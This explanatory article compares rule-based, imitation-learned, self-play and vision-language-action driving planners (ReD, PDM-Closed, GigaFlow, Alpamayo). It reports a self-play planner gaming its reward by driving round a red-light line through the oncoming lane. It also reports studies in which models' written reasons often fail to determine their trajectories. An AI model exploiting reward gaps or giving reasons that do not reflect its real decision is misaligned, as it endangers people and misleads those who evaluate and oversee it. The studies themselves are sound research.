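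ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. The theory holds that living things act so as to keep observing what they expect and prefer. A fish expects to be surrounded by water, and a driver expects to stay on the road and hit nothing. ReD repeats the following steps every 0.2 seconds:

1. The simulated driver observes the other car. It does not receive the car's exact distance or speed, only the angle that the car takes up in its field of view and the rate at which that angle grows. Psychologists call this growth "looming", and Wann, in *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, reviews it among the cues that people use on the road. The simulated driver can't detect growth slower than 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 metres wide and 50 metres ahead, this means that it notices nothing until the gap is closing at about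 3 metres per second. At 100 metres, the figure is about 12.5.
2. It updates its belief about the other car. The belief consists of 75 samples, each a possible position and motion. ReD projects the samples six seconds ahead with random changes in steering and acceleration, and favours futures in which the other car obeys the rules of the road. Once the other car breaks a rule, for instance by crossing the centre line, ReD stops favouring those futures and its predictions spread out.
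3. It checks its current plan. ReD calculates how far the likely results fall short of the best possible ones, and treats the shortfall as surprise. It adds this to a running total, *E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ + λεₜ, where *E*ₜ is the total at time step *t*, εₜ is the new surprise and λ sets how quickly surprise builds up. While the total is below 1, the driver keeps its plan and extends it by one step.
4. When the total reaches 1, it looks for a new plan. ReD generates 100 candidate sequences of acceleration and steering, keeps the ten best, generates another 100 similar to those, and continues for ten rounds. The candidates have to allow 0.2 seconds for moving a foot between the pedals.
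5. It carries out the first action of its plan, and the cycle starts again.

In its search, ReD tries to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Schumann and colleagues define it by a formula that, in slightly simplified notation, is:

*G*(π) = Σ [ −*g*ₚᵣₐ(τ) − *g*ₑₚᵢ(τ) ], summed from τ = *t* + 1 to τ = *t* + *H*

- *G*(π) is the expected free energy of a plan π, given what the driver currently believes. Lower is better.
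- π is the plan, a sequence of accelerations and steering rates.
- Σ means that the terms for all the future time steps are added together.
- *t* is the present time step, τ is a future one, and *H* is the number of steps that the driver looks ahead. ReD uses 30 steps of 0.2 seconds.
- *g*ₚᵣₐ(τ) is the pragmatic value, which measures how well the plan satisfies the driver's preferences at step τ. It is the average of ln *p*(*o*) over the observations *o* that the driver thinks possible at that step. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *p*(*o*) is higher for observations that the driver prefers.
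- *g*ₑₚᵢ(τ) is the epistemic value, the amount that the driver expects to learn at step τ about the true state of the traffic.

The preferences in *p*(*o*) are to keep a chosen speed, brake and steer gently, stay in lane and on the road, avoid collisions or at least soften them, and leave a safe distance. The researchers gave a pragmatic value of −1,000 to driving on a lane boundary or in an opposing lane, −10,000 to a collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and −15,000 to leaving the road. ReD therefore penalises crossing a line but will do it when the alternatives look worse. Look's textbook planners work in a similar way.

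In one simulation, ReD is driving 1.5 seconds behind another car at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) when that car brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change its plan, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot. It therefore starts to slow down after 1.4 seconds, having travelled 21 metres.

### How closely ReD matches people

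Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with people in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted thirteen of its parameters by hand to fit the first two, then tested it on the third without further changes.

| Conflict | Human data | How ReD compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes hard | Pooled response times from earlier experiments, and braking strength from two sets of real-world recordings | It responded later when the gap was longer and braked harder when the danger was more urgent, as people do |
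| An oncoming car enters the lane | The Leeds simulator study | It escaped in the same directions and, like most people, collided at the medium angle (in 82.3% of runs). Median response times were close, but at the shallow angle it typically steered at least half a second late |
| A car turns into the lane without giving way | First encounters in the Guelph simulator study | Median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. It had slightly fewer collisions with the car that never stopped |

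The third comparison is the best evidence for ReD, because the researchers did not use those results to tune the model. It is still a modest test, because the human sample was small and each conflict involved only one other vehicle, which did not react to the simulated driver. ReD's response times also varied less than people's, since every run simulated the same driver. The simulator studies took place in Britain and Canada, and drivers elsewhere may expect different things of each other.

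Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time to see which mattered. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, ReD responded far faster than a person would, and it avoided every collision with the turning car that never stopped. But it did worse when the oncoming car approached at a shallow angle, because it braked to a halt before it was clear which side would be free and then couldn't steer out of the way.

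In another test, ReD could consider ten times as many plans, and collisions at the medium angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6% of runs. If the model is right, people crash in this situation partly because they can compare only a few options in the time they have. There is no reason to build that limit into a driverless car with a faster computer. This counts against the claim that a car needs human-like cognition, at least in emergencies, if the claim means that the car must make decisions by the same mechanism as people.

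The results provide less evidence about whether active inference is the right theory of the mind, because removing epistemic value, a distinctive part of the theory, made little difference in these tests. The researchers acknowledge that ReD without it would resemble model predictive control, a standard engineering method for choosing actions by predicting their results. But they report that epistemic value matters when something blocks the driver's view.

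### What people do badly

ReD and NIEON both represent a sober driver who is watching the road, but many real drivers are drunk or distracted. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes involving a driver over the 0.08% alcohol limit accounted for about 30% of US road deaths in 2023, and those involving a distracted driver for about 8%. The distraction figure is probably too low, because police often can't establish what a driver was looking at.

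In the Guelph experiment, about a tenth of the participants who faced the car that never stopped hit it without any noticeable reaction. Schumann and colleagues suggest that these people may have been distracted, and ReD does not simulate distraction.

People also make mistakes at ordinary junctions. On the University of Nottingham's *Current Research* page, a psychologist estimates that about 100 people in the UK, and up to 100,000 worldwide, die each year because a driver pulls out into the path of an oncoming vehicle, often a motorcycle. These crashes usually happen in ordinary situations.

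A sober, attentive reference driver is therefore a stricter standard than the average motorist. A car could crash less often than drivers do on average and still do worse than ReD in an emergency.

### What ReD leaves out

In all three comparisons with human data, another vehicle is on a collision course and the driver responds within seconds. In Rasmussen's terms, ReD covers practised reactions and a short search for a way to avoid the collision, but not the knowledge-based behaviour people use when they have to work out what is going on.

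ReD represents another vehicle by its position and motion, so it cannot distinguish a stalled van from one waiting in a queue. It also cannot represent an officer's wave. The researchers chose the relevant traffic rules, such as staying in lane or giving way, separately for each scenario, whereas a driver who meets the officer has to work out which rule applies.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes surprise from uncertainty and says that surprise always depends on what a particular observer expects. In ReD, surprise has a narrower meaning than in everyday use, because it measures only how badly the current plan is likely to turn out. A person who saw a van lying on its side in a field would be surprised and might slow down in case someone needed help. ReD would measure no surprise, because the van would not interfere with its plan.

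Waymo says that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. That would bring the model closer to everyday driving, but the published comparisons do not test this ability against people. Even a successful test would not cover how people interpret gestures and unusual scenes. To compare a car with people at the stalled van, researchers would first have to record how people behave there.

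### Can a company build its own benchmark?

Waymo would benefit if ReD responded slowly, because a slower reference driver crashes more often in simulation and makes Waymo's cars look better by comparison. The company has already cited a model of a human driver in public, after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica.

Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Waymo, which also paid TU Delft for part of the research. The paper discloses both facts, along with two related patent applications. Waymo researchers also co-wrote the Leeds study, which supplied some of the human data for tuning the model. Even moderate changes to one parameter, λ, the rate at which surprise builds up, can alter response times considerably.

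Waymo and TU Delft have released the research code and simulation data, so outsiders can rerun the tests, change λ and see whether the published value favours slow responses. The journal has also published the peer review file. This largely answers the objection for the published model. But the licence allows only non-commercial uses, such as research, teaching and benchmarking for academic or applied research publications. The code is also not enough to check Waymo's claims about a particular collision, which would require the car's recordings and the exact settings Waymo used.

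A benchmark from a public body can also be wrong. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested two reference driver models from a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping. They reconstructed 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in front of a driver, and replaced the driver's response with each model's. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other braked much earlier than the real drivers, and Olleja and colleagues judged it too careful.

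The real drivers avoided a crash in all 38 cases because the researchers had selected only near-crashes, so this record doesn't show how well people do in general. The method is still a useful check, and independent researchers could apply it to ReD with recordings that were not used in ReD's design. Regulators may also be able to compare ReD with other models. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that BERTHA, an EU-funded project, has developed driver models meant to represent the variety of human driving.

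## What does a learned planner add to one built from rules?

Many rule-based planners choose a trajectory much as Waymo's ReD does, by generating possible plans and scoring them. Engineers write the scoring formula for a rule-based planner, whereas a learned planner learns which plans to favor from recorded driving or practice in simulation. The difference matters most when the car encounters something the engineers left out of the formula.

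### Candidates and scores

PDM-Closed is a simple rule-based planner that researchers often use as a yardstick. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the steps that it repeats as it drives:

1. It searches a map for lanes that lead to the destination and takes their centre line as its path.
2. It forecasts the movement of other road users by assuming that each one keeps its present speed and direction.
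3. It generates 15 candidate trajectories. These combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, a metre to the left and a metre to the right.
4. It simulates how the car would move over the next four seconds on each trajectory.
5. It scores the results for obeying traffic rules, making progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best one leads to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

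The speeds come from the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets the car's acceleration with this formula:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)ᵟ − (s₀/s)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle in front and *s*₀ the gap it should keep. The engineers also choose *a*, the maximum acceleration, and δ, which controls how the acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. On an empty road, the last term is close to zero and the car speeds up to *v*₀. Once the car has stopped at the proper distance behind the stalled van, *v* is zero and *s* equals *s*₀, so the bracket is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 and the car stays where it is.

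None of the 15 candidates would get the car past a van that fills the lane, because moving a metre sideways is not enough. Better scoring wouldn't help, since the manoeuvre the car needs is not among the candidates.

How engineers combine the scores also matters. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the scores for collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction, so a zero on any one of them rules out a trajectory. It adds the scores for time to collision, progress and comfort, with weights of 7, 5 and 2, so the planner can accept a rougher ride in return for more progress. The direction score falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0 as the car drives farther against the traffic, so a planner with this formula could accept a short trip into the oncoming lane but not a long one.

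### The stalled van in numbers

Suppose engineers add the missing option, a path round the van through the oncoming lane. The planner discards any path that leads to a collision and chooses the remaining one with the fewest penalty points. In this invented example, waiting carries 1 penalty point for every second the car has already stood behind the van, and crossing the solid line carries 30.

| Situation | Cost of waiting | Cost of crossing | What the car does |
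|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, road clear | 10 | 30 | Waits |
| 31 seconds, road clear | 31 | 30 | Crosses |
| 31 seconds, car approaching | 31 | Discarded | Waits |
| 12 seconds, road clear, officer beckons | 12 | 30 | Waits |
| 31 seconds, road clear, officer signals stop | 31 | 30 | Crosses |
| 31 seconds, road clear, van is queuing at a red light | 31 | 30 | Crosses |

The car passes the van once it has waited for more than 30 seconds, although the engineers wrote no rule for passing a stalled van. The manoeuvre follows from the two penalties and the ban on collisions that they did write. If they raised the penalty for crossing to 60 points, the car would wait for a minute. The planner needs a record of how long it has waited, because if it only added up the penalties for the next three seconds, it would compare 3 points for waiting with 30 for crossing every time and never pass the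 van.

The score has no term for the officer's signal, so the signal doesn't affect what the car does. The car stays where it is for another 18 seconds while the officer beckons, and it drives off even when the officer has raised an arm to stop it. It also pulls out to pass a van that is only waiting for a green light, because the formula counts seconds but doesn't include why the van has stopped.

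Engineers can repair each of these faults. They could remove the penalty for crossing when an officer beckons, and have the planner discard every path forward while an officer signals stop. But they have to think of the case first, and the perception module has to recognize the officer's gesture reliably enough for the new rule to work.

### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, engineers collect recordings of people driving and train a network to produce the same trajectories. They measure its error with a loss function. A simple one is:

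L(θ) = (1/N) Σ |f(sᵢ; θ) − aᵢ|, summed from i = 1 to N

- *N* is the number of recorded examples.
- *s*ᵢ is the situation in example *i*, such as the road layout and the movements of nearby vehicles.
- *a*ᵢ is the trajectory that the human driver followed.
- *f*(*s*ᵢ; θ) is the trajectory that the network produces, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters.

Training changes θ little by little to make *L* smaller. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network called PDM-Open in this way on about 177,000 examples. It receives the centre line of the lane and the car's movement over the past two seconds, and returns the car's positions over the next eight seconds.

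A network trained on enough recordings of drivers passing stalled vans can learn how long they wait, how fast they go and how much room they leave. Engineers don't have to specify any of this or set a penalty for crossing a line. The network may also learn to respond to an officer's gestures, but only if its input shows them and the recordings contain enough examples.

One of imitation's two well-known faults is that errors compound. People mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so even a slight drift takes the car into situations that few recordings cover. In one simulated scene, PDM-Open's errors began to compound after half a second, and it eventually left the road.

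Dauner and colleagues measured the effect on nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. PDM-Open scored 86 out of 100 for matching the human trajectory but only 50 when it controlled the car. The Intelligent Driver Model scored 38 for matching the human trajectory and 76 for driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that adding altered examples to the training data and training in a closed loop did not fully solve the problem.

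The other fault is learning a cue that merely accompanies the right action, such as the car's own recent movement. A network that continues whatever the car was doing might never set off from behind the van. Copying the driver's previous action is one of the shortcuts that researchers have found in learned planners, according to Look.

Dauner and colleagues tested a version of PDM-Open that wasn't given the centre line. When they added the car's recent movements to its input, its score for matching human drivers rose from 69 to 72, but its driving score fell from 50 to 34. One would expect this if the network relied on the car's past movement as a shortcut, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

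### Practising in simulation

A planner can also learn by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). In self-play, copies of the planner control all the traffic, so the other drivers improve as it does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained this way at Apple in a simulator called GigaFlow.

The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on variations of eight maps. Each simulated driver had to reach random destinations. It gained reward for arriving and for keeping to its lane, and lost reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements. The weights on these rewards and penalties varied at random between drivers, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against the traffic. Each driver had access to its own weights but not the others', so it had to cope with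 neighbours it couldn't predict.

One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that training costs less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the whole run at under $8,000. The planner was trained without human driving data, yet it beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or the behaviour of other road users.

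In further tests, the planner overtook a vehicle that stopped in front of it and chose another route when there was an obstruction 156 metres ahead. Self-play can therefore produce something like the van manoeuvre without a rule for it or a human example to copy. Even with more practice, the planner could not learn to respond to the officer's gesture, because GigaFlow represents each road user only by its size, position, direction and speed.

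When copies of the trained planner drove all the vehicles and prioritised safety, they averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues contrast this with a US average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures are hard to compare because the simulated drivers encountered only copies of themselves and received data about nearby vehicles without having to interpret camera images. The researchers acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception.

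Self-play also leaves engineers with a reward to write, and a planner can exploit gaps in it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. On one set of test routes, their two planners scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against 93 for GigaFlow. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had much less practice, so this does not show that GigaFlow's results were wrong. The failures are still informative:

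- **Red lights.** The simulator marked a red light with a line across only the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars that crossed it. One planner learned to go round the line through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16% of the 110 violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because the training and test simulators defined a violation differently.
- **Stop signs.** The map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so the researchers gave no penalty for failing to stop. The planner usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. In 14% of the 117 violations they watched, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.
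- **Passing.** Some cars tried to pass the vehicle in front while another was coming towards them. Both cars braked, and then neither made way for the other.

The car that got round the red line did what its reward encouraged, much as the car in the invented example drove off against the officer's signal. The learned planner still needed the missing rule, but the rule now had to be part of the reward.

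A planner that practises only with its copies may also become hard for people to drive with. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions", and propose adding a little human data. It is also unclear how much the copies contribute. In *DriveZero* (2026), a planner trained with up to ten copies of itself had twice as many training updates as one trained among other simulated traffic, but did about as well. Practice in a closed loop may matter more than what controls the other cars.

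### How Alpamayo turns images into a trajectory

A planner that receives only boxes and speeds can't use what people know about police officers. Vision-language-action models are meant to bring such knowledge into driving. The chip maker NVIDIA has published a family of them called Alpamayo, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design of the first.

The largest part of the model is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language backbone. NVIDIA adapted it to the physical world with 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video, then added more driving data. The backbone receives images from several cameras, the car's recent movements and any text, such as a navigation instruction. It then writes a short "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to things it has detected in the scene. For the van, this might read, "Cross the line to the left because the van is blocking the lane and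 an officer is waving traffic through."

A smaller diffusion module, which NVIDIA calls the action expert, produces the trajectory. It uses the backbone's internal representation of the images and the written explanation to output an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. A simple physical model turns these into positions.

Diffusion helps because there may be several good ways to handle a scene. Some recorded drivers wait behind a van and others pass it. A network that has to give one answer with a small average error may settle on a path between the two, which could lead into the back of the van. A diffusion module learns to turn random noise into one complete manoeuvre or another. In training, it receives a mixture of a recorded manoeuvre and noise:

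*a*ₜ = t*a* + (1 − t)ε

Here *a* is the recorded sequence of accelerations and curvatures, ε is random noise, and *t* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The module learns to predict *a* − ε, the direction from the noise to the recording. When the car is driving, the module starts with fresh noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted *a* − ε. The car can wait or pass depending on the starting noise.

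NVIDIA used a large set of labelled video clips to train the model to explain its decisions. Human labellers first looked at the two seconds before a driver acted, so that they could not cite something that happened later. They then chose from a fixed list of 15 driving decisions and wrote the explanation. Other AI models labelled most of the data in a similar way, and people verified roughly a tenth.

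The list covers the van case well, because one of the decisions is briefly and intentionally crossing a lane line to pass a blockage. The labellers could name any relevant cause, so an explanation could also include an officer's signal. However, they had instructions to remove clips with illegal or unsafe driving. This is generally sensible, but it may also remove cases in which a driver had a good reason to break a rule.

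In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning rewards good trajectories, explanations that another AI model rates highly, and agreement between the explanation and the action. (Whether the words actually steer the car is a separate question, because a model can write a plausible reason for a choice that it made on other grounds.)

In NVIDIA's own closed-loop simulation tests, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that only produced trajectories. The model also drove on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to produce each plan. That is quick enough to decide whether to pass a van, but it is a noticeable delay when a child runs into the road, because a car at 30 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Yu and colleagues see an unresolved conflict between the slow reasoning of language models and the speed that vehicle control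 requires.

Making the model larger has so far helped only modestly. NVIDIA's 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, scored 1.50 ± 0.13 in the company's closed-loop simulator. A 10-billion-parameter predecessor scored 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap. On recorded driving, the average error of the better guesses was almost the same, at 0.911 and 0.916 metres.

### Rules against learning on the same test

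The best-known comparison of rule-based and learned planners comes from nuPlan, which tests them in simulated scenarios lasting 15 seconds each. The planner receives a detailed map and the true positions of all other road users. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car. Planners earn points for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and leaving enough time to avoid a collision. A serious fault, such as causing a crash with another vehicle, usually reduces the score for the whole scenario to zero.

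In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that rule-based planners easily outscored learned ones. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic, while PlanCNN, the best purely learned planner they tested, scored 73 and 72. Even the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule-based planner then more than twenty years old, beat every learned planner they tested.

That result is now history. Le Large and colleagues collected newer scores, and the table adds PlanCNN for comparison.

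| Planner | How it chooses | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN (2023) | Learned from people | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (2023) | Rules | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from people | 91.21 | 85.37 |
| GigaFlow | Learned by self-play | No score given | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive with post-processing | Learning and rules | 94.81 | 92.96 |
| Mosaic (2026) | Learning and rules | 95.56 | 94.18 |

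The gap of about 20 points has almost disappeared in tests with replayed traffic, and GigaFlow scores higher than PDM-Closed in tests with reactive traffic. Planners that combine both approaches score highest. Mosaic takes one proposal from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive, rejects any that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, and scores the rest. Each planner alone caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios, while Mosaic caused 16, evidently because the two planners often fail in different scenarios.

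Such combinations make it harder to say what learning has achieved. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out that the score of a learned planner with an added correction module reflects both parts. In FlowDrive's own results, for example, post-processing raised the score with reactive traffic by more than seven points.

The nuPlan benchmark also has features that favoured PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed's scoring formula closely resembles nuPlan's own, and the benchmark's reactive vehicles follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, on which PDM-Closed is built. *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges that this similarity may give such planners an unfair advantage. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the usual set of scenarios mainly covers basic driving. A harder set exists, but its scenarios were chosen because PDM-Closed had done badly on them, so they are not necessarily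 difficult for every planner.

*RAD-LAD* (2026) shows how much this choice matters. Its rule-based planner can change lanes and find a new route, which PDM-Closed can't. It scored 80.53 on the harder set with reactive traffic, 5.34 points more than PDM-Closed. Many of the hard scenarios therefore needed only another option among the candidates, not learning, as with the van in front of a planner that can move only a metre sideways.

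The nuPlan scores are weak evidence of how a planner would handle the invented example of the van and the officer. Each test lasts 15 seconds, and the car in that example would still be waiting when the test ended. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that nuPlan does not penalise running a red light, so a planner can score well without learning when a traffic rule applies or when an exception overrides it. High scores also do not carry over easily to new cities, where both PDM-Closed and a learned planner lost about half their points or more in *Shift & Drift* (2026).

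Look's experiments remove another advantage that nuPlan gives rule-based planners, because his planners had to work with UniAD's imperfect perception. Nine of his sixteen textbook planners still drove better than UniAD's own planner in realistic simulation, and the best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the best textbook planner, but the textbook planner had no advantage when another car steered straight at it.

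UniAD is an older system, though, and WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. Look's results show that a good set of rules can beat a mediocre learned planner even when perception is poor, but not that rules are better in general. None of these scores is close to 100.

### How developers combine the two

The systems that developers describe use learning for much of the driving and rules to check or support it. NVIDIA sells DRIVE AV, driving software for cars ranging from those that need an attentive human driver to fully driverless ones. It has two "stacks", or complete sets of software. One is an end-to-end model for complex situations, and the other is a classical, safety-certified system with its own perception and planning. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving while the classical stack runs in parallel and provides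 "safety guardrails".

NVIDIA's product page describes Alpamayo as deployed on the end-to-end stack, but the published models are too large to run in cars, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page last updated in August 2026. Developers instead use them in data centres as "teachers" to train smaller models for the car's own computer. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027.

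PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, uses a planner trained partly by self-play to generate several trajectories (PlusAI, 2026). A layer of rules called Guardrails then checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. The design resembles PDM-Closed, but the candidates come from a learned model instead of a fixed set of 15.

Waymo's taxis also divide the work. Their vision-language model can prompt a change of route but does not drive the car by itself. Alpamayo 2 Super can be used in a similar way, because it can output a high-level decision such as "yield" or "change lanes" for a conventional planner to carry out.

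That arrangement could fill the gap in the invented score. The language model would interpret the officer's wave, and the rule-based planner would lower the penalty for crossing and look for a safe path. The arrangement would only work as well as the model's interpretation. NVIDIA measured how much the model's high-level decisions overlapped with the correct ones on 94,000 labelled clips, and found an overlap of about 75% for sideways movement, 74% for lane choice and 62% for speed.

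The order in which a car applies learning and rules also affects what it can do. If a learned planner plans a path across the solid line because an officer has beckoned, but a safety layer then rejects every path that crosses a solid line, the car will stay behind the van. The safety layer must either include the same exception or check only for physical danger and leave traffic rules to the planner.

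### What learning gains and what it costs

A learned planner mainly frees engineers from having to name every detail that should affect a decision. A model trained on camera images can respond to hazard lights, an open van door or a driver on the pavement with a phone, even if nobody programmed a response to any of them. GigaFlow shows that a planner can also discover useful manoeuvres through practice. However, a learned planner may still rely on the wrong details, as the shortcuts in imitation learning show.

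A learned planner is much harder to inspect. In the invented example, anyone can read the 30-point penalty, work out when the car will cross the line and confirm it with a single test. GigaFlow's network has 6 million parameters and Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion, and none of them is the penalty for crossing a line. Engineers can still remove a vehicle from a scene to find out whether it affected the choice, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did, but the result may not hold for another scene. A written explanation would be easier to inspect, provided that it is the real basis for the decision.

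Compliance is also harder to guarantee with a learned planner. A rule-based planner that discards every path through a red light will never choose one, as long as perception reports the light correctly and the rule covers the situation. A learned planner only tends to stop. GigaFlow has a setting for how much a red light matters, and lowering it makes the planner more likely to run one, but even the maximum setting does not rule this out. Sisask and colleagues set every penalty to its highest training value for their tests, and their planner still drove around the red line.

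Correcting a learned planner takes longer too. An engineer who wants a rule-based planner to stop at every stop sign can add a condition and test it the same day. Sisask and colleagues would have to mark the stop signs separately on their map, add a penalty for not stopping and retrain the planner. Training took eight to ten days for each model. They would also need to repeat their other tests, because retraining can change any part of how the planner drives.

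## When a driving model gives reasons in words, do the reasons decide what it does?

A vision-language-action model such as Alpamayo might steer a car round the stalled van and give the officer's wave as its written reason. If that reason were true, it would help an evaluator tell whether the car had made an exception or simply ignored the line. But the trajectory might have depended only on the lane to the left being clear, whatever the written reason.

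Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the decision. An explanation can describe the scene correctly and match the manoeuvre without being faithful, so testers have to change the explanation and see whether the driving changes with it.

### Changing the words but not the pictures

With the van, the test would have four steps:

1. The model receives the camera images, writes that it will cross because an officer is beckoning, and plans a path round the van.
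2. The tester replaces this reason with another, that the car will wait because the officer has signalled stop. The images stay the same.
3. The model plans again from the same images and the new text.
4. The tester compares the two trajectories. If the car still crosses, the written reason did not decide the manoeuvre.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested this less directly, by removing different kinds of information from driving models' training. Removing the written reasoning barely changed their planning scores, but removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. The results show that a model can learn to plan without writing reasons, but a model that has learned to write them may still use them.

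In October 2026, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, published results from the direct test. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four models:

- AutoVLA generates its reasoning and its movements as one sequence, so it has the text available when it chooses each movement.
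- ORION's planner receives an internal code from the language model instead of the written text.
- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write a single sentence before a separate module plans the trajectory. They share a design, but the version of R1 in the study had learned only from examples, while 1.5 had also been through reinforcement learning.

The researchers made five kinds of edit.

| Edit | What replaces the model's reasoning | Example |
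|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | A sentence about a toll gate turning green disappears |
| Filler | Meaningless dots of the same length | A sentence about keeping in lane becomes a row of dots |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision | Nudging left round a truck on the right becomes nudging right round a truck on the left |
| Negate | A fixed template that denies the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes carrying on because the path is clear |
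| Swap | A decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to follow the car in front |

Even a harmless change of wording can disturb a neural network's output. Manalu and colleagues therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reasoning, with the same meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Effect of an edit = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

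Here D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. "Edited", "original" and "paraphrased" stand for the trajectories the model plans from each version of the text.

To judge the size of each effect, the researchers also blanked the camera images and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that shift. The tests used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV.

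| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Shift with blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

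Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Giving AutoVLA a decision from an unrelated scene moved its trajectory barely more than a paraphrase did. The "mistake" edits affected Alpamayo-R1, but the other two kinds of edit that changed the decision in the text had hardly any effect.

Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to meaning, with shifts of 14% to 19% of the blanking effect. Yet deleting its reasoning moved the trajectory no more than paraphrasing it did. The model apparently gets most of what it needs to plan from the images and the car's recent motion, but a misleading sentence can still push the plan off course.

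The 19% effect isn't necessarily small, because it is relative to the effect of blanking every camera, which is a drastic change. The "mistake" edits moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is more than the width of most cars. But these figures measure only how far the trajectory moved, whether through a change of speed or direction, so a large shift doesn't prove that the car did what the new text described.

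Editing the written reasons also makes them conflict with the camera images. A car whose cameras show a child in the road should not drive on because someone has altered the text, so the model may respond weakly to false text because it sensibly gives more weight to the images. That is a good reason to drive this way, but it doesn't make the explanation reliable, because an investigator who used the car's log would still be relying on a sentence that had little to do with the trajectory.

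### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models did what they had written when nobody edited the text. They took the scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, then looked at which side its trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its words in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5 matched in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about what tossing a coin would achieve. (ORION committed itself to a side too rarely for a conclusion.)

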